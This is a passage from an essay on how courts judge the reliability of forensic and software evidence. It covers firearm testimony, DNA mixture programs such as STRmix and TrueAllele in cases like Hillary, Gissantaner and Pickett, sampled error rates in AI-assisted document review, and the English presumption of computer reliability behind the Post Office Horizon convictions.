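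The trial judge again found the testimony admissible, but the Supreme Court of Maryland reversed by four votes to three and ordered a new trial. It held that the studies supported testimony that the marks on a bullet were consistent or inconsistent with those from a particular gun, but not an unqualified statement that the gun had fired the bullet. That left what *Joiner* called an analytical gap between the method and the opinion. The majority did not question that firearm identification is generally reliable, as Newsday's *Maryland's highest court limits use of ballistics evidence at trials* noted. Abruquah had not asked the court to exclude it altogether.

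AFTE rejected the decision, arguing that the majority gave too small a role to jurors, who can weigh weaknesses in the evidence themselves, and left unclear what counts as "unqualified" testimony. The second complaint has some merit. In August 2025 a Maryland appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown firearm "could not be excluded" as the source of ammunition from two crime scenes (Mealey's, *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says*, 2025).

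Testimony that a gun "could not be excluded" avoids overstatement, but a juror cannot tell how much it means. The examiner might have found a near-perfect match or almost nothing. In the first Ames study, examiners failed to exclude the wrong gun in 35 percent of non-matching comparisons, while they declared a false match in only 1 percent. PCAST's approach would give jurors more information. If a court admits firearm evidence at all, the examiner would report the error rate from suitable black-box studies along with the conclusion.

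## DNA mixture software: testing a program whose answers nobody can check by hand

Fingerprint and firearm examiners compare marks by eye, and a second examiner can look at the same marks. When a sample contains DNA from several people, the conclusion often comes from a computer program whose calculations no analyst could repeat by hand. Two leading programs are STRmix, developed by government scientists in New Zealand and South Australia, and TrueAllele, owned by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) cites STRmix's creator as saying the program has been used in more than 220,000 cases worldwide.

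### Why analysts cannot read a mixture by eye

Forensic laboratories examine DNA at a standard set of locations, called loci, where the number of times a short sequence repeats varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele. A person inherits one allele from each parent, and the pair is that person's genotype at the locus. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and measures the lengths of the copies, which produces a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly indicates how much DNA was present. A good sample from one person produces one or two peaks at each locus, so an analyst can read off the genotype and compare it with a suspect's.

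In a mixture, the analyst must work out which peaks belong together. Five alleles at one locus may come from three people, one of whom left only a single allele, or from four people, as the Sixth Circuit explained in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Two contributors may share an allele, so one peak contains DNA from both. Small samples are harder because the copying process is partly random. A contributor's allele may fail to appear (drop-out), or a stray fragment may show up as an extra allele (drop-in). Copying also produces "stutter", small false peaks beside the real ones, which can look like the alleles of someone who left very little DNA.

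Analysts working by eye became good at interpreting DNA mixtures from two people but struggled with mixtures from more. Over the past two decades, laboratories interpreting the same mixtures have often reached widely different results, according to *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

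### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

The programs use a method called probabilistic genotyping. The analyst decides how many people contributed to the sample and enters settings for the laboratory's equipment, such as how often stray alleles appear. The program then proposes a genotype for each contributor and each person's share of the DNA. It calculates the peaks this combination should produce and compares them with the measured peaks. After trying a very large number of combinations, it gives the most weight to those that best predict the measured peaks. It then compares the suspect's genotype with the weighted combinations.

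The result is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another:

LR = Pr(*E* | *H*₁) / Pr(*E* | *H*₂)

Here *E* is the set of measured peaks, *H*₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and *H*₂ is the hypothesis that an unrelated stranger did instead. A ratio above 1 supports *H*₁, and one below 1 supports *H*₂.

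Suppose that at one locus three genotypes could explain the peaks from the smaller contributor:

| Genotype | Weight | Share of population | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5% | 0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 10% | 0.03 |
| C | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 |
| All others | 0 | 65% | 0 |

Each weight represents how well a genotype predicts the peaks. The average weight for a random stranger is 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08. If the suspect has genotype A, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.08, or 7.5. If he has genotype C, it is 1.25, and if he has none of the three genotypes, it is zero.

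A ratio of 7.5 is weak evidence, but the program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, which it treats as independent. Ten loci like this one would give about 560 million. Small errors multiply too, so if the weights for A and C were 0.5 and 0.2 instead, the ratio at one locus would fall from 7.5 to about 5.3, and the ratio for all ten would fall to about 16 million.

People often mistake a likelihood ratio for the odds that the suspect left the DNA. Even the judges in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) described it that way, as comparing the probability that one person was a contributor with the probability that somebody else was. The odds that the suspect left the DNA also depend on the other evidence, as they do with a fingerprint match. If the odds were one to a million before the DNA test, multiplying them by a likelihood ratio of 49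 million would give odds of 49 to 1, or a probability of 98 percent, if the program's assumptions are right.

### What a test on made-up mixtures can show

Because nobody knows for certain whose DNA is in a crime-scene sample, laboratories test the programs on mixtures they make from known people's DNA. They check whether the program gives high likelihood ratios to those people and low ratios to everyone else. These tests work like the black-box studies of fingerprint examiners, except that the testers know who is in the mixture but not what the likelihood ratio should be. Butler and colleagues concluded that there is "no single, true likelihood ratio" for any sample, because the number depends on the analyst's assumptions, the model and the laboratory's procedures.

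Testers can partly check a program by comparing a mixture with thousands of people who did not contribute to it. If the program's probabilities are right, at most one in *x* of these comparisons will give a ratio of *x* or more. By definition, any result with a ratio that high is at least *x* times less probable when the suspect did not contribute than when he did, so the combined probability of all such results for non-contributors cannot exceed 1/*x*. If well over one in 100 non-contributors get a ratio of 100 or more, the program overstates the evidence.

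This check becomes impractical at the very high ratios that prosecutors often present. Testers would need about 147 million comparisons without a failure to show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that non-contributors get a ratio of 49 million no more than once in 49 million comparisons. A jury has to trust the model for ratios above the range that testers have checked.

The results also apply only to mixtures like those in the test. Abebe and colleagues note that more than 20 factors affect how well these programs work, including the number of contributors, the amount and condition of the DNA, each person's share of it, and whether any contributors are close relatives. A program that performs well on two-person mixtures may fail on five-person ones. Butler and colleagues therefore consider reliability a matter of degree, and say an expert can judge it in a given case only with test data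 from samples of similar complexity. They found that the proficiency tests analysts take consist mostly of single-source samples and simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

### People v. Hillary

In October 2011 someone strangled a 12-year-old boy, Garrett Phillips, in his apartment in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with the family. They took dozens of DNA samples. The State Police laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample it could compare with his DNA, except scrapings from the fingernails of the boy's left hand, where it could neither include nor exclude him.

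The laboratory sent its data to Cybergenetics in 2013, and TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. Prosecutors still charged Hillary the following year. They later had the laboratory send the data to John Buckleton in New Zealand, who ran it through STRmix, a program he helped develop. The prosecutors wanted to show the jury the STRmix result.

In the St. Lawrence County Court's *People of the State of New York v. Oral Nicholas Hillary* (2016), Judge Felix Catena found STRmix generally accepted among scientists, which satisfied the Frye test that New York uses. But he excluded its results, without deciding which program was right, because the State Police had never validated STRmix on their own equipment. The program needs six settings specific to the laboratory that produced the data. Buckleton had taken values from other sources that he considered reliable, and he counted on what he called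 "the forgiveness of the system" to absorb any inaccuracies. He had set the drop-in rate at zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Buckleton agreed that validation by the laboratory was best practice.

The person who chooses the software's settings can be swayed by the other evidence in a case, although advocates often point out that the software itself, unlike a human examiner, cannot. In the first email to Buckleton, the prosecutor wrote that the genetic profile from the fingernails appeared to be consistent with the defendant. There is no evidence that this affected Buckleton's choices, but an analyst who did not know it would have been better for the job.

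Catena, who tried the case without a jury, acquitted Hillary in September 2016. In *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016), the rival developer Cybergenetics blamed the disagreement on STRmix's use of only some of the data and asserted that all the data together showed Hillary "wasn't there". That claim goes further than the inconclusive result described in Catena's decision. Nobody knew whose DNA was under the boy's fingernails, so the disagreement showed that the choice of program and data mattered but could not show which program had erred.

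### United States v. Gissantaner

The validation problem in Michigan was narrower, because the state's laboratory had tested STRmix before using it. A neighbor told police that Daniel Gissantaner had a gun, which he could not lawfully possess because of a felony conviction. They found a pistol in a chest that belonged to his roommate. An analyst decided that the DNA on the pistol came from three people, and STRmix estimated their shares at 68, 25 and 7 percent. Gissantaner matched the smallest contributor, who had left about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, the amount in eight or nine cells. The likelihood ratio was 49 million.

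The trial judge, Janet Neff, excluded this evidence after a long hearing, mainly because she found that the laboratory had not properly validated STRmix on samples like this one. Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020) recounts that a group of forensic and legal scholars supported her on appeal. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed her decision in March 2021.

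Judge Jeffrey Sutton applied the Daubert factors to STRmix. It was testable because laboratories could make mixtures with known contributors. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had addressed it, at least two of them by people unconnected to its development. More than 45 of the country's roughly 200 forensic laboratories used it. In a study of 300,000 people who had not contributed to a mixture, the program excluded 99.1 percent, and most of those it wrongly included had low ratios.

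Sutton noted that the Michigan laboratory had tested one mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 4 percent of the DNA and another in which he supplied only 26 picograms. The laboratory's supplementary data listed two more small contributions, and the FBI had tested mixtures below both of Gissantaner's figures. These tests answer the complaint that nobody had tested the program in this range, but they don't show how well it did there, because the laboratory's supplementary data omitted the likelihood ratios and false positive rates. Sutton thought these gaps were for the jury to consider, especially since the government had offered more data and Neff had declined it.

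He was also puzzled that anyone would trust STRmix's estimate of 7 percent and then doubt the program because the share was so small. But a program might estimate from peak heights that someone left little DNA and still be poor at determining whose it was.

Even a correct likelihood ratio would not have settled the case. The government had to prove that Gissantaner possessed the gun, and STRmix addressed only whether his DNA was on it. Eight or nine cells might have reached the gun on his roommate's hands, after a handshake or contact with the same kitchen objects. Butler and colleagues warn that such a ratio does not show how or when DNA arrived, and that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce similar ratios. This is a problem of fit, like the one in the Bendectin case, though Sutton left it for the trial.

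### The dispute over source code

A validation study does not require anyone to read a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Defendants want to read the code because it may contain a mistake the tests missed, or may not carry out the method its developers describe.

The defendants' main example is the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in more than 1,300 cases from 2011 to 2017. According to a brief in Pickett from the technology group Upturn, a systems engineer named Nathan Adams found coding errors in FST after a federal judge ordered the release of its code. He also found that the code did not carry out the methods used in FST's validation studies. If he was right, those studies tested a different program from the one that produced the evidence.

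The New Jersey judges concluded that FST was unreliable and that the city had to abandon it. A New York judge who had also ruled against FST acknowledged, in an opinion that FindLaw (2019) reproduces, that the overwhelming majority of the state's trial judges took the opposite view of its reliability. By then the medical examiner had replaced FST with STRmix.

The history of STRmix is even more contested. The New Jersey judges wrote that analysts had discovered misleading coding errors in 2015, after a court forced the developers to reveal the code. The developers replied that several briefs in the case had misstated the facts (STRmix 2021). New Jersey prosecutors later denied that any code review had revealed "catastrophic errors". A program can contain errors that affect no verdict, so the existence of errors alone proves little. The Alcotest, a breathalyzer, was a better precedent for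 the defense. New Jersey's highest court had ordered its manufacturer to disclose the code, and independent reviewers found significant errors in it.

### State v. Pickett

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased and arrested Corey Pickett and another man, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis connected Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns were unsuitable for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program also connected him to the revolver.

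Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company, testified for two days at a hearing on whether TrueAllele was generally accepted. Pickett's lawyers then asked for the source code. Perlin replied that the company had already supplied more than thirty validation studies and publications, that competitors could profit from the code, and that reading it would be pointless. The code had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical text, and he estimated that one person would need eight and a half years to read it.

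Cybergenetics did offer an inspection. Pickett's expert, Adams, could look at the code on a computer the company provided, under supervision and on camera, and take notes only by hand. He would automatically owe $1 million if he broke the agreement. Adams objected that he could not test the program properly without running the code, and that a ban on email would keep him from consulting biologists and statisticians. The company later dropped some conditions but kept the limits on notes and Adams's broad liability. The trial judge refused to order anything more.

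The Appellate Division reversed in February 2021. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may see the code of novel DNA software, along with its testing records and bug reports, under a court order that protects the company's secrets. The trial judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to safeguard the company's property, and any other relevant facts. The judges pointed out that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to keep it from someone on trial for murder. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

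Upturn made perhaps the strongest argument for disclosure when it pointed out that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. A programmer can introduce one mistake while fixing another, so a good result for an old version may not hold for a new one. Testing the new version would also have answered that concern, without anyone having to read 170,000 lines of code.

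### What has happened since

Most later rulings have favored the developers. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals upheld a finding that TrueAllele's approach was generally accepted. But in 2024, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in *United States v. Russell* that a trial judge had been wrong to admit STRmix evidence without a hearing. The court relied heavily on the 2021 draft of the NIST review.

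NIST published the final version of its review of DNA mixture interpretation in December 2024, after receiving 63 sets of comments. Butler and colleagues had set out to assess how reliable such interpretation is, but gave up on an overall assessment for casework, largely because there is no true likelihood ratio to compare the programs' answers with. They call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool, but only where tests on similar samples support its use. They also found that the public data still lacked the detail outsiders need to judge the method's reliability. They declined several laboratories' invitations to examine validation records privately, because the public would then simply have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

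In March 2025, after twelve days of testimony and argument, Judge Marc Lemieux of the Superior Court of New Jersey found STRmix reliable, both in general and in the two laboratories that had used it (*State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, 2025). By then the state was using a test based on the Daubert factors. Computer scientists testified for the defense that nobody could call the program reliable without a comprehensive review of its software, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. A jury later convicted Caneiro of four murders, and Lemieux denied him a new trial in April 2026 (*State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, 2026).

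A month earlier, a federal appeals court had refused to order the disclosure that Pickett had won. In the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identification, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Judge Bove held that the defense did not need the source code to test the program. The defense had the algorithm, a log of code changes, and the chance to run TrueAllele on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Cybergenetics had also run five unrelated programs on the evidence and obtained similar ratios. This agreement is good evidence against a mistake peculiar to TrueAllele's code, but weaker evidence against an error in the laboratory's data or an assumption that all six programs share.

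A defense expert had testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of 170,000 lines would have about 1,000 errors, though most might be harmless. Another of Anderson's experts had seen TrueAllele's code in an earlier case, with less access than he wanted, but named no specific fault that would support the argument. Bove dismissed the argument as speculation.

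Bove was less demanding about the company's own figures. Perlin had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed validation studies, which Bove considered a matter for cross-examination. One of Perlin's studies found a false positive rate of 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, Perlin estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion. That rate is too low to measure by counting errors, so it must rest on the model, and it doesn't account for mistakes outside the model, such as a mislabeled sample. If such mistakes gave an innocent person a very high ratio once in 10,000 cases, the DNA evidence could raise the odds of a defendant's guilt by a factor of at most about 10,000, whatever ratio the program reported.

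### Robust adversarial testing

Abebe and colleagues think that both sides in the source-code dispute rely on incomplete checks. Reading the code can uncover programming mistakes, but it doesn't show how often the program gives wrong answers. Validation studies measure errors, but on samples the researchers chose, which may not resemble the defendant's. They describe a hypothetical program that is correct on 99 percent of mixtures and always wrong on the rest. Despite its high average accuracy, it would be useless to a defendant whose sample is in the other 1 percent.

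They propose that the defense should choose the tests. Let *A* be the program and *F* a family of test sets, each containing samples that share some feature with the defendant's. A rule called *check* decides whether the program's performance on a test set is acceptable, for example whether its false positive rate is below a certain level. The program passes if

*check*(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*.

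The program must pass every test set, so a good average cannot make up for failing one. If the defendant's sample has two contributors and 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, one set might contain other two-person mixtures with that amount. Another might contain two-person mixtures analyzed on the same manufacturer's equipment, and a third mixtures in which one person left two to four times as much DNA as the other.

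The defense would first assemble samples with known contributors, mostly from existing validation studies. It would then pick the features that matter in the case and select samples that match them, singly and in combination. Finally, it would choose a performance measure and a passing level, with guidance from researchers on what the field considers acceptable. If too few samples match to measure performance with confidence, the program fails. The proponent therefore bears the burden of missing data, as under Rule 702.

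The danger is that a defense lawyer would choose only samples on which the program is known to fail. Abebe and colleagues reply that the rules of evidence already exclude irrelevant tests, but they acknowledge that their proposal does not settle what happens when the prosecution disputes the choice of samples.

A sound program could also fail by chance. If it had a 5 percent risk of failing each test set, and the defense chose 20 independent sets, it would fail at least one of them 64 percent of the time. Narrow sets also tend to have too few samples. Showing that an error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 independent tests without an error, while one of the main public collections has only several hundred mixtures of two, three and four people in total. Testers can compare each mixture with many non-contributors, but those comparisons are not independent, because the same mixture may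 cause errors in many of them. A strict version of the test could therefore exclude nearly all such software, as Abebe and colleagues recognize.

The proposal also depends on the defense having the program and someone who can run it. Some vendors refuse research licenses to independent academics while telling judges that their software has passed peer review. But access alone may not be enough. In Caneiro, prosecutors complained that most of the defense experts had never tried STRmix. Because few defense lawyers can test software themselves, Abebe and colleagues want researchers to build ready-made testing tools and governments to pay for technical staff in public defenders' offices. The Legal Aid Society in New York City already has a unit with such staff.

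## Machine review of documents: AI conclusions accepted on sampled error rates

Nobody knows the right answer for a crime-scene DNA mixture, so laboratories have to test their software on other samples and argue that these are similar enough. Lawyers who use software to search documents have an easier problem, because they can read a random sample of the same documents and see how often the software was wrong. American courts have accepted such software on this basis since 2012.

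Lawyers use machine review for discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may have millions of emails to search, and for a long time junior lawyers read them one by one. In technology-assisted review (TAR), senior lawyers mark a few thousand documents, called the seed set, as relevant or irrelevant. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, looks for features that distinguish the two groups and scores the remaining documents. The lawyers correct it over several rounds until its predictions agree closely enough with their decisions. They then choose a cutoff score, and usually nobody reads the documents that score below it.

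### Recall, precision and elusion

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the software finds. Precision is the share of the documents it keeps that are relevant. The party asking for documents cares most about recall, because it never sees what the software discarded.

Suppose the software keeps 100,000 documents out of 1,000,000, and 80,000 of those it keeps are relevant. Its precision is 80 percent. To calculate recall, the lawyers also need to know how many relevant documents are among the 900,000 it discarded. They can estimate this with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discards. If they read 3,000 and find 30 relevant ones, the elusion rate is 1 percent, which suggests that the software missed about 9,000 documents. Recall is then

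80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) ≈ 90%.

Another sample would probably have contained slightly more or fewer than 30 relevant documents. The 95 percent confidence bounds on the elusion rate are about 0.7 and 1.4 percent, or about 6,100 to 12,800 missed documents. Recall is therefore between roughly 86 and 93 percent.

A low elusion rate can mislead if relevant documents are rare. If 10,000 of the million documents were relevant and the software discarded everything, the elusion rate would still be 1 percent, but recall would be zero.

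### The comparison with human reviewers

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) tested the assumption, held by many lawyers, that reading every document was the most accurate method. It used data from a 2009 exercise run by NIST, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the failed energy company Enron for documents that met mock legal requests. Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, chose two teams that had used software on five requests between them. They compared these teams with law students and professional reviewers, who had judged samples of the same collection by eye. When a team disputed a reviewer's decision, a senior lawyer ruled on it.

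| Average over five requests | With software | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The people using software read only 1.9 percent of the documents on average. Their advantage in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant and varied greatly between requests. For documents about Enron's financial forecasts, recall was 86.5 percent with software and 25.2 percent without. For documents about football and gambling, the two methods did about equally well.

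Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65 percent of the misses to be plain mistakes and only 4 percent to be debatable. In one case, a reviewer handling a request about the destruction of documents had rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am".

Cormack had worked on one of the two software teams, and the teams could consult the senior lawyer whose opinion later counted as correct. The manual reviewers, however, had more detailed written guidance. The results are good evidence that skilled people with software can do at least as well as hired reviewers, but they don't show that every product or team will.

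### Da Silva Moore and Rio Tinto

Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, gave the first court approval in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). Five women had sued the advertising company Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search. The women's lawyers accepted software in principle but objected to how MSL planned to use it.

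MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an expected cost of $200,000. Peck refused to approve a cutoff before anyone knew what it would leave out. Under the protocol he accepted, MSL's senior lawyers would train the software on a random sample of 2,399 emails and on documents found by keyword searches, including searches the women's lawyers had suggested. After seven rounds of corrections, they would read another 2,399 documents that the software had rejected. The women's lawyers would see every non-privileged document used in training and testing, and how MSL had marked it.

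The women's lawyers argued that the plan violated Rule 702. Peck answered that Rule 702 governs what a jury may hear at trial, not how lawyers search for documents. Whether an email is admissible depends on the email itself, however someone found it. If MSL had wanted to present the software's results to the jury as evidence, the rule would have applied. The acceptance of TAR is therefore not a precedent for admitting AI claims under Daubert. But much like a judge who asks for an error rate, Peck cared less about the science inside the vendor's "black box" than about whether it produced high recall and precision.

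The women's lawyers also complained that the protocol did not say how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before MSL failed the test. Peck thought it was too early to decide. One highly important document among the discards might require retraining the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter. He expected the search only to be much better than the alternatives at a reasonable cost, not to be perfect.

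Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* (2015), Peck wrote that it was "now black letter law" that courts would allow TAR when the party producing the documents wanted to use it. He also thought it wrong to hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because the resulting legal disputes could cost more than the software saved. This standard is comparative, so a method with 77 percent recall is acceptable if the realistic alternative finds 59 percent. It would be harder to defend where people could decline to act on any available method, as a jury can when it acquits.

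### Why sampling worked

Sampling was practical because people can judge individual documents quickly. The University of Waterloo team in the NIST exercise took between 3 and 22 seconds per document, depending on the stage. The software also makes the same kind of decision many times, so a random sample of its decisions shows how accurate the rest are likely to be. Because the sample comes from the lawsuit's own documents, nobody has to argue that test conditions resemble the real case.

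The required sample barely grows with the collection. The protocol in Rio Tinto included a formula for estimating the share of relevant documents to within 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. It requires a sample of 2,395 for a million documents and only about five more for ten million. But a small error in the elusion rate can cause a larger error in recall. In the example above, an uncertainty of about 0.4 percentage points in the elusion rate changed recall by up to 4 points.

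In Da Silva Moore, the other side could also see the protocol and the lawyers' markings, and could return to the judge if the results looked wrong. It had a strong reason to look for mistakes.

### Disagreement about the right answers

An elusion test assumes that the lawyers who read the sample recognize relevant documents, but lawyers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack describe an earlier study by Ellen Voorhees, in which professional searchers judged the same documents independently. Any two searchers agreed on only 42 to 49 percent of the documents that at least one of them called relevant.

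Herbert Roitblat and colleagues had two professional teams review 5,000 documents that a company had already reviewed for the Justice Department during a merger. One team had a recall of 77 percent and a precision of 61 percent when a senior lawyer settled the teams' disagreements. The same work had a recall of 49 percent and a precision of 20 percent when measured against the company's original selection. A recall figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whose judgments were treated as correct.

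Such mistakes can matter more than sampling error. If the lawyers in the worked example had overlooked half the relevant documents in their sample, the software would have missed about 18,000 documents instead of 9,000, and recall would be about 82 percent. If they had instead wrongly marked 1 percent of irrelevant documents as relevant, they would have counted about 30 relevant documents in the sample even if the software had missed none.

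The lawyers who train the software may also prefer not to find documents that hurt their client. This was why Peck told MSL to share its seed set, including the documents marked irrelevant. By the time of Rio Tinto, judges disagreed about whether they could require this. One had ordered full access, while another found no authority to do so. In a lawsuit between Bridgestone and IBM, a later check found relevant documents among those marked irrelevant in the seed set. Peck thought that estimating recall and sampling the discards could give enough assurance without access to the seed set. He added that the seed set matters much less when the software keeps learning throughout the review.

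Parties also argue about the tests. According to the law firm Sidley, the parties in Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024) disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. The plaintiffs wanted a sample with 98 percent confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, while OpenAI wanted 95 percent and 5 points. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' version requires about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's fewer than 400.

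### Generative AI as the reviewer

LinkedIn went a step further in Schulte v. LinkedIn, an antitrust suit by its paying subscribers. It used Relativity aiR, a generative AI product in which a large language model follows lawyers' written instructions, without a seed set. The AI's decisions about relevance were final, and people checked samples from each category. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), who had by then left the bench for private practice, calls the July 2026 ruling the first federal decision to accept this use of generative AI. But the subscribers did not challenge that use, so Judge Laurel Beeler did not have to decide whether the software was accurate enough.

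The subscribers asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the AI's decisions. Beeler refused to order LinkedIn to disclose them. The parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR, and she counted Relativity aiR as a form of TAR. She would have ordered more disclosure only if the subscribers had shown a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's search, but they had pointed only to the number of documents under review, 204,444.

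This requirement is hard to meet, because an elusion estimate is one of the best ways to find out whether a search is deficient. It also puts the burden on the party with less information. Rule 702 requires the proponent to show that a method is reliable, but here the subscribers had to show that LinkedIn's method was unreliable before they could see how well it had worked.

LinkedIn had also used 25 keyword searches to remove documents before the AI review. Beeler allowed this because searching everything would have required processing several terabytes, and the subscribers had not shown that the keywords were too narrow. But an elusion test on the AI's discards does not count relevant documents that the keyword searches removed. If the searches kept 80 percent of the relevant documents and the AI found 90 percent of those, the overall recall would be 72 percent.

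Other parties have negotiated better access. A week after Schulte, a judge in the same federal district approved an agreement in James v. Cerebras that covered generative AI. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the agreement required records of changes to the AI's instructions, a sample of the discarded documents at 95 percent confidence, and an elusion rate of at most 3 percent. That limit is less strict than it sounds, because in the worked example it would allow 27,000 missed documents and a recall of 75 percent.

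ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes that lawyers who want an opponent's error rates should negotiate for them at the start of the case. Judges can still order some disclosure. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2 ruling in which another judge in the district required Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked irrelevant.

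### Can the same approach work for AI-written text?

New York's court rules require lawyers who use AI to understand its limits and review its work carefully. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 paper by James Williams of the New York courts and the University at Buffalo, argues that lawyers lack the evidence to do this. Courts and bar associations ask for error rates that nobody has measured, then fall back on training, checklists and human review. Williams considers technology-assisted review (TAR) the one exception in legal AI, because it sorts a fixed set of documents, people can check a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard it must meet is a rate.

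According to Williams, generative AI lacks these advantages. Checking some outputs takes as much work as producing them. For example, a brief may omit an important precedent without any sign of the gap in the text, so a reviewer would have to repeat the research. Each generated document is also unique, so lawyers cannot estimate its reliability from repeated trials. A single fabricated citation in a court filing is also a different kind of failure from missing 5 percent of relevant documents.

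The argument is about writing, but generative AI can also sort documents. In Schulte, it did the same task as older TAR software, and lawyers could have measured its recall in the same way. The difficulty depends more on the task than on the technology.

Researchers can measure how often an AI system makes mistakes in legal memos of a certain kind, even though each memo is unique. Emails are unique too, and a sample still shows how often a classifier is wrong about them. Williams cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of questions. Williams also asks researchers to measure more such rates for specific tasks. But those researchers would have to choose the test questions, while lawyers using TAR can sample the documents in their own case, so a rate measured on research questions about New York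 law may not hold for a brief about Mississippi law.

The effort of checking AI work is a serious problem for a lawyer with one brief, but less so for an organization that uses the same tool thousands of times. If a court system produced 30,000 AI-written research memos a year, experts could redo the research for 300 of them, which would take about 1 percent of the work of researching them all by hand. If they found no serious omissions, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all the memos had one. An elusion test looks for omissions in the same way. Experts would probably disagree more about whether a memo had left out an important case than about whether an email concerned shredding, so the results would be less certain than those of an elusion test.

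Williams is right that courts do not tolerate a small rate of fabricated citations, but knowing the rate would still be useful. If a tool invented one citation in 1,000, a brief with 40 citations would have about a 4 percent chance of containing at least one. A lawyer can remove that risk by looking up all 40, which is much less work than redoing the research. Missing even one crucial document in discovery can also be a serious failure, as Peck recognized when he declined to set a limit in advance.

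Mistakes that are harder to spot are a better reason to measure error rates. Williams describes how Patty Liu and colleagues tested AI tools that look for errors in legal citations. The tools reliably caught citations to cases that did not exist, but not citations that misrepresented real cases. The tool that caught the most errors found 83 percent of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones, so a lawyer using it would still have to read the cases.

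## The Post Office Horizon convictions: what happens when computers are presumed reliable

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not, so a prosecutor can use its records without first showing that it was reliable. In the United States, by contrast, Rule 702 requires the party offering expert evidence to justify it before the jury hears it. Under the English presumption, the state-owned Post Office won convictions against hundreds of the people who ran its branches, using figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon.

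### Section 69 and its repeal

The presumption began with simpler machines. BCS's *Law relating to computer generated evidence* (2024) quotes the old rule, under which courts assumed that "mechanical instruments" were working properly at the relevant time. For example, a driver who blamed a faulty traffic light had to offer some evidence of the fault.

In 1984 Parliament adopted a stricter rule for computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the main part of the section. A computer document was inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

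Judges did not make section 69 hard to satisfy. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, required no computer expert and accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. Four years later, it considered a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong by more than an hour. As vLex's *DPP v McKeown* records, section 69 applied because the machine included a computer, but the Lords allowed the reading because the wrong clock did not affect the measurement of alcohol.

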